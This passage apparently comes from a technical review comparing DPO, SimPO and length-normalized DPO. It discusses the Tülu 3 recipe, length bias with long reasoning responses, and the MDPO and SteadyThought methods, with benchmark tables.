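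Results in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024), which introduces SamPO, a length-corrected version of DPO, suggest that the starting model matters too. On Tulu2-13B, an SFT model, SimPO scored more than 10% below DPO on GSM8K and more than 3% below it on TruthfulQA. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through preference training, SimPO was among the few methods that improved on DPO's average over five accuracy tests.

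The TruthfulQA result conflicts with the original paper, where SimPO beat DPO on that test in three of four settings. Bias seems unlikely to explain this, because the SamPO paper proposes a rival method but still reports a result for Llama-3-8B-Instruct that favours SimPO. The more likely reason is that a model that has just finished SFT has more to change, and SimPO has no reference model to limit that change. This can't be the full explanation, however, because Mistral-Base and Llama-3-Base had also just finished SFT, and SimPO improved TruthfulQA in at least one of them.

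### What Tülu 3 adopted

The final Tülu 3 models use length-normalized DPO rather than SimPO, with a $\beta$ of 5 and one pass through the data. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 271,000 pairs, and the 70-billion-parameter model on about 334,000. *Tulu 3* credits length-normalized DPO to the SimPO paper. Meng and colleagues had added it to an appendix in July 2024, after other researchers asked whether SimPO's components would help DPO. They found only inconsistent benefits.

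The developers based their choice of loss on the small ablation above. They report no SimPO run on the final data or at 70 billion parameters, so the finished models' good scores don't show which loss is better. Other choices mattered as much as the loss. For example, lowering the learning rate from 5e-7 to 2e-7 on the final 70B data raised the average from 71.1 to 74.4, a bigger change than many of the differences between losses.

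Limite 1B uses the same variant and the same $\beta$, which shows that the recipe has spread but isn't a new test of it.

Tülu 3 also weakens the practical case for dropping the reference model. Its developers saved memory by storing the reference log-probabilities before training, which Meng and colleagues had called possible but not standard. They lowered peak memory further by running the winning and losing responses through the model separately instead of together. Training losses were nearly identical to those of the standard implementation.

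### When one response is six times as long

Length normalization matters most when the two responses differ greatly in length. This is common with reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. One correct solution may take 500 tokens, while another attempt at the same problem may take 3,000.

If the short response is the winner and DPO uses $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is almost zero once the summed log ratios differ by 30. DPO can reach that difference without changing the winner's probability, by lowering the log-probability of each of the loser's 3,000 tokens by 0.01, which makes each token about 1% less likely. The gradient weight is then 0.05, and training on this pair practically stops, although the model would write much the same text as before.

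With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, SimPO's target is for the preferred response's average log-probability per token to exceed the rejected response's by 0.5, regardless of length. If the averages start out equal and the preferred response's doesn't change, the rejected response's typical token probability has to fall by 39% to reach that target, which would be noticeable in the output.

The model would learn nothing here from summed log-probabilities without a reference model, because at an average of −0.5 per token, the preferred response already scores 1,250 higher before training begins.

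### Correcting mathematics at three levels

Long solutions raise a second problem. A wrong solution often begins with several correct steps, and a loss that rejects the whole solution may make those steps less likely too. Lin (2025), in *MDPO*, addresses this by applying SimPO's loss to three kinds of pairs:

- Whole solutions, where the winner reaches the correct answer and the loser doesn't.
- Continuations from the point where the reasoning goes wrong. The method cuts a failed solution after each step, samples several continuations from each cut, and counts how many end in a wrong answer. A step that raises the error rate is unreliable, and the winner is a correct continuation from just before it.
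- Single steps with a calculation error. GPT-4 finds the first such step and corrects it, and the method checks that the corrected version leads to the right answer.

In the last two cases, the correct steps before the error go into the prompt, so they don't count towards either response's average log-probability. This suits SimPO because when two responses of different lengths share an opening, SimPO's gradients on the shared tokens don't cancel. Moving those tokens into the prompt removes the problem.

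Lin trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct on 30,000 pairs built from the GSM8K and MATH training sets:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7 | 54.2 |
| DPO | 81.9 | 54.6 |
| SimPO | 82.1 | 54.9 |
| Step-DPO | 82.1 | 55.1 |
| MDPO | 83.4 | 56.5 |

SimPO leads DPO by 0.2 points on GSM8K, or about three of the test's 1,319 problems, which is too small a difference to show that SimPO is better. MDPO's lead over SimPO is larger, at 1.3 points on GSM8K and 1.6 on MATH, but its training data also included new problems with harder numbers, so its loss may not account for the whole lead. MDPO improved Llama-3-8B-Instruct by about one point on each test.

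Lin attributes part of the gain to SimPO's reward matching the quantity that guides generation. That argument is weak because sampling follows the summed log-probability rather than the average (see the theory section). Keeping correct steps out of the rejected text is a more convincing explanation.

### Teaching a model to stay with an idea

*SteadyThought* (Peng, Yang et al., 2026) uses SimPO's loss to counter "under-thinking", a reasoning model's tendency to abandon a promising approach and try another. The training pairs come from the model's own solutions to competition mathematics problems.

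It first looks for points where the model changes direction. These are marked by a phrase such as "alternatively" or "another way", or by a spike in entropy (unusual uncertainty about the next words) on both sides of a break between steps. From each point, the model continues its previous idea while the software suppresses words like "wait" and "however". If this continuation reaches the correct answer, it becomes the winner, and what the model originally wrote after the switch becomes the loser. The question and the previous idea form the prompt.

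The winner is usually much shorter than the loser, so these pairs are a good test of length normalization. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, with average response lengths in tokens.

| Training | MATH-500 accuracy | Length | AIME 2024 accuracy | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4 | 4,724 | 62.1 | 10,895 |
| DPO, whole responses | 91.8 | 4,495 | 60.8 | 10,812 |
| DPO, from the switch | 92.8 | 4,594 | 60.0 | 10,628 |
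| SimPO, whole responses | 93.6 | 2,908 | 60.8 | 9,151 |
| SimPO, from the switch | 93.4 | 2,139 | 64.6 | 7,640 |

DPO hardly shortened the responses, even when it trained on the same continuations as SimPO. This would be expected from the arithmetic above, since DPO can reach a low loss with a tiny change to the log-probability of each token in a long rejected response. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length normalization, because SimPO also has a margin and no reference model. A run with length-normalized DPO would have separated the effect of normalization from those of the other two differences.

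On a smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model, SimPO cut the average length on MATH-500 by only 8% when trained on whole responses, but by 39% when trained only on the text from the switch onward. Normalization wasn't enough for this model without the more precise pairs. The two whole responses in a pair share everything before the switch, and because the winner is shorter, part of the SimPO update makes that shared text more likely.

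On four benchmarks, training from the switch shortened the responses of four models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters by 19% to 35% on average and raised their accuracy by 1.9 to 4.0 points. The reductions in length are large and consistent, but the accuracy gains are less certain. On AIME 2024, for example, Qwen3-8B gave only six more correct answers in 240 attempts, eight at each of 30 problems.

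Some of the gain may also come from a cap on response length. Peng and colleagues stopped every response at 14,336 tokens, and Qwen3-8B averaged nearly 11,000 on AIME before training, so it probably reached the limit on some problems. A model that writes shorter responses will finish more of them, even if it reasons no better. On a coding benchmark, training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 71.8% to 83.2%, but suppressing words like "wait" during generation raised it to 80.3% without any training.

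Peng and colleagues tested whether models that had learned to persist would also persist with a bad idea. They gave the models a wrong first approach and had them continue from there. After training, Qwen3-8B recovered and reached the correct answer 26.6% of the time, up from 23.5% before, and its continuations were about 30% shorter.
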